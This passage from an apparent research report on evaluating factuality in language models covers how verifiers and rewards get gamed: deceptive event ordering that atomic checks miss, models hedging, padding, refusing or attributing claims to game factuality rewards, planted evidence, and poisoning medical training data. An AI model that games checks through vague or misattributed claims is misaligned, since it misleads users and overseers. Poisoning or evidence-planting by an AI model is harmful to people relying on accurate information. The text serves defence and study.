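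FActScore checks each fact separately, and all of them were true, so it predictably did no better than chance. The same model did much better when it read the whole text. Splitting answers into atomic claims therefore removes the evidence of this kind of deception, even though it makes verification manageable.

DoveScore adds a check on the order. It multiplies the share of events that are correct by

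1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order) / (all pairs of events)

and combines the result with a score for facts that have no order, such as the length of the road. For the two sentences about the contractor, the only pair is the wrong way round, so the score is zero. But a subtle lie changes very little. In the hardest set, only 5% to 15% of the pairs were out of order, so even a perfect check on a summary made up entirely of events would give it 0.85 to 0.95. DoveScore picked the honest summary 57.9% of the time there, slightly less often than the best existing checker.

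Zheng and colleagues used a 2024 model and long fictional texts, and current models may do better. Order also doesn't cover every case, because a model can leave out something important, as in the headline about vaccinated people and Covid deaths. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that formal logic can't solve this, because a program that accepts whatever follows validly from true premises will accept statements from which readers draw false conclusions.

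One defence is to give the verifier a separate verdict for claims that are literally true but misleading. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that language models use such a verdict too rarely, even when their instructions allow it. A developer who adds this verdict therefore needs to test whether the verifier uses it.

### Saying less, or saying it vaguely

A model can also avoid being wrong by making fewer or vaguer claims. The most extreme cases were the three-word biographies and the 93% refusal rate that Amatya and colleagues found when testing training methods. Vague answers are harder to spot because they still appear to answer the question.

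Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to the bypass having cost £40 million. Under the reward that deducts 0.6 points per claim, stating that figure scores −0.2 on average, and leaving it out scores zero. Writing that the bypass "cost tens of millions" scores 0.4, because that is certainly true. The vague claim therefore scores higher than leaving the price out, and higher than stating the exact price unless the model assigns that price a 100% probability.

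A model can also game the rating by attributing a false claim to a source. "Local reports put the cost at £40 million" is true, because the *Gazette* did report it, but it leaves the reader with the wrong price. A verifier can deal with this by checking the reported claim as well as whether somebody reported it. To discourage vagueness, the developer can set a target for the amount of detail, as Li and colleagues did when they measured recall, or train the model to give a specific figure and its confidence in it instead of a vague figure.

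### False evidence

An attacker can also plant pages that support a false claim where a verifier will find them. If the verifier treats the pages as independent, a few pages written by the same person can look like strong evidence.

Evidence can hint at a false claim without asserting it, so it need not contain anything a checker could disprove. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) studies how models respond to such evidence and how to make them less susceptible to it. Presentation alone can also sway a verifier. In *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking on Chinese misinformation, 57% of the models' explanations shifted to fit a claim after the researchers reframed it. The models sometimes cited false authority themselves, and about 30% of their replies on breaking news contained stock assurances, for example that outlets such as the BBC had covered the event widely.

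The main defences are to limit the verifier to sources with a good record, to require support from pages that didn't copy one another, and to exclude the claim's own publisher from the evidence. The first defence makes the claim check depend partly on rating sources, so anyone who can pass off a lookalike site as a newspaper can also supply the verifier with evidence.

Human fact-checkers read more critically, but an attacker can use decoys to take their time away from real claims. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* mentions a campaign called Operation Overload, which flooded analysts with requests to debunk material.

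### Poisoned medical training data

False text can also corrupt a model during training, before any verifier sees its answers. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation that cost about $5 to generate. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to produce harmful medical statements. They still scored as well on standard medical tests as models trained on the original text, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have detected the problem.

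One response is to train only on curated medical sources. This keeps out most planted text, because an outsider can't easily add pages to a medical database. But curated collections contain errors too. Alber and colleagues point out that PubMed still lists papers recommending lobotomy.

Their own defence checks claims against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. A program extracts the medical relationships from a model's answer and flags any that the graph doesn't contain. This caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Those figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flagged passage in five was harmless.

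The check worked without anyone knowing which documents were false or where they came from, which a source rating could not have done. It also avoids the weakness of a verifier that searches the web, since planting a page doesn't change the graph. However, the program will flag a true finding that is too new or too obscure to be in the graph. The method still depends on a trusted source, though a much smaller one than the web, because somebody had to decide which relationships to include. It screens a model's answers after training but doesn't repair the poisoned model.

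### Who can do it, and what they gain

| Method | Who can use it | Main cost | What one success lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike site | A group with money and patience | Running a site that passes review | Everything the site publishes |
| Bought domain | Anyone who can afford the domain | The purchase price | Everything published until a rater notices |
| Material on a trusted domain | Advertisers and contributors | One placement | Usually one article |
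| Copied pages | Anyone with many domains | Very little per page | One story, repeated |
| Padding, hedging or reordering | The model in training | None | A habit that affects all its answers |
| Planted evidence | Anyone whose pages the verifier finds | A few pages per claim | One claim, wherever the model makes it |

A source rating takes more effort to game than a claim rating, but gaming it gets good labels for more false claims. If a new owner made 1% of the *Gazette*'s 180,000 checkable claims a year false and kept the score of 90, about 1,800 false claims a year would carry a good label. To get the same number past a verifier, an attacker would have to plant evidence 1,800 times. But a rater who discovers the change can withdraw all the site's labels at once, whereas a verifier has to find planted evidence claim by claim.

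Unlike other forms of gaming, padding and hedging require no effort or bad intent. They are also the easiest to detect, since the developer can read the model's answers and measure their length and detail. A lookalike site may go unnoticed for months because the developer never looks at it.

### Using both ratings

Whether a second rating closes gaps or opens new ones depends on how the developer combines it with the first. Suppose a source filter accepts 10% of false claims and 90% of true ones. Suppose the verifier accepts 4% of false claims and 73% of true ones, the rates for VeriScore in Amatya and colleagues' hand-checked sample. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results are:

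| A claim counts as true if | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The source passes | 10% | 90% |
| The verifier accepts it | 4% | 73% |
| Both do | 0.4% | 66% |
| Either does | 13.6% | 97% |

Requiring a claim to pass both the source filter and the verifier lets through a tenth as many false claims as the verifier alone, but loses a third of the true ones. Accepting a claim that passes either check is worse than using the source filter alone, because an attacker can choose the weaker check.

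The 0.4% rate assumes that the source filter and the verifier make independent errors, but a good lookalike site makes their errors correlated. Once the site has passed the filter, the verifier may treat the site's pages as evidence for the site's own claims. If the verifier then accepts half of the false claims that get past the filter, the combined rate rises to 5%, slightly worse than the verifier's original 4%. Excluding a publisher's own pages from the evidence for its claims would restore some of the protection, but only if the developer knows which other sites the same owner runs.

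Joint estimation can be gamed in a way that neither rating can alone. Because it scores a source on its past claims, a site can build a good record with easy truths and then use it to make lies credible. If a site publishes 95 trivial facts and five falsehoods, its accuracy is 95%, so on a yes-or-no question its support multiplies the estimated odds that a falsehood is true by 19. The Hindi film site in Google's data got its high trust score in much this way, presumably unintentionally. Copy detection doesn't help, because the site hasn't copied anyone. Core's rule of counting only informative claims would help, because it would exclude the 95 trivial facts and leave only the five falsehoods in the site's record.
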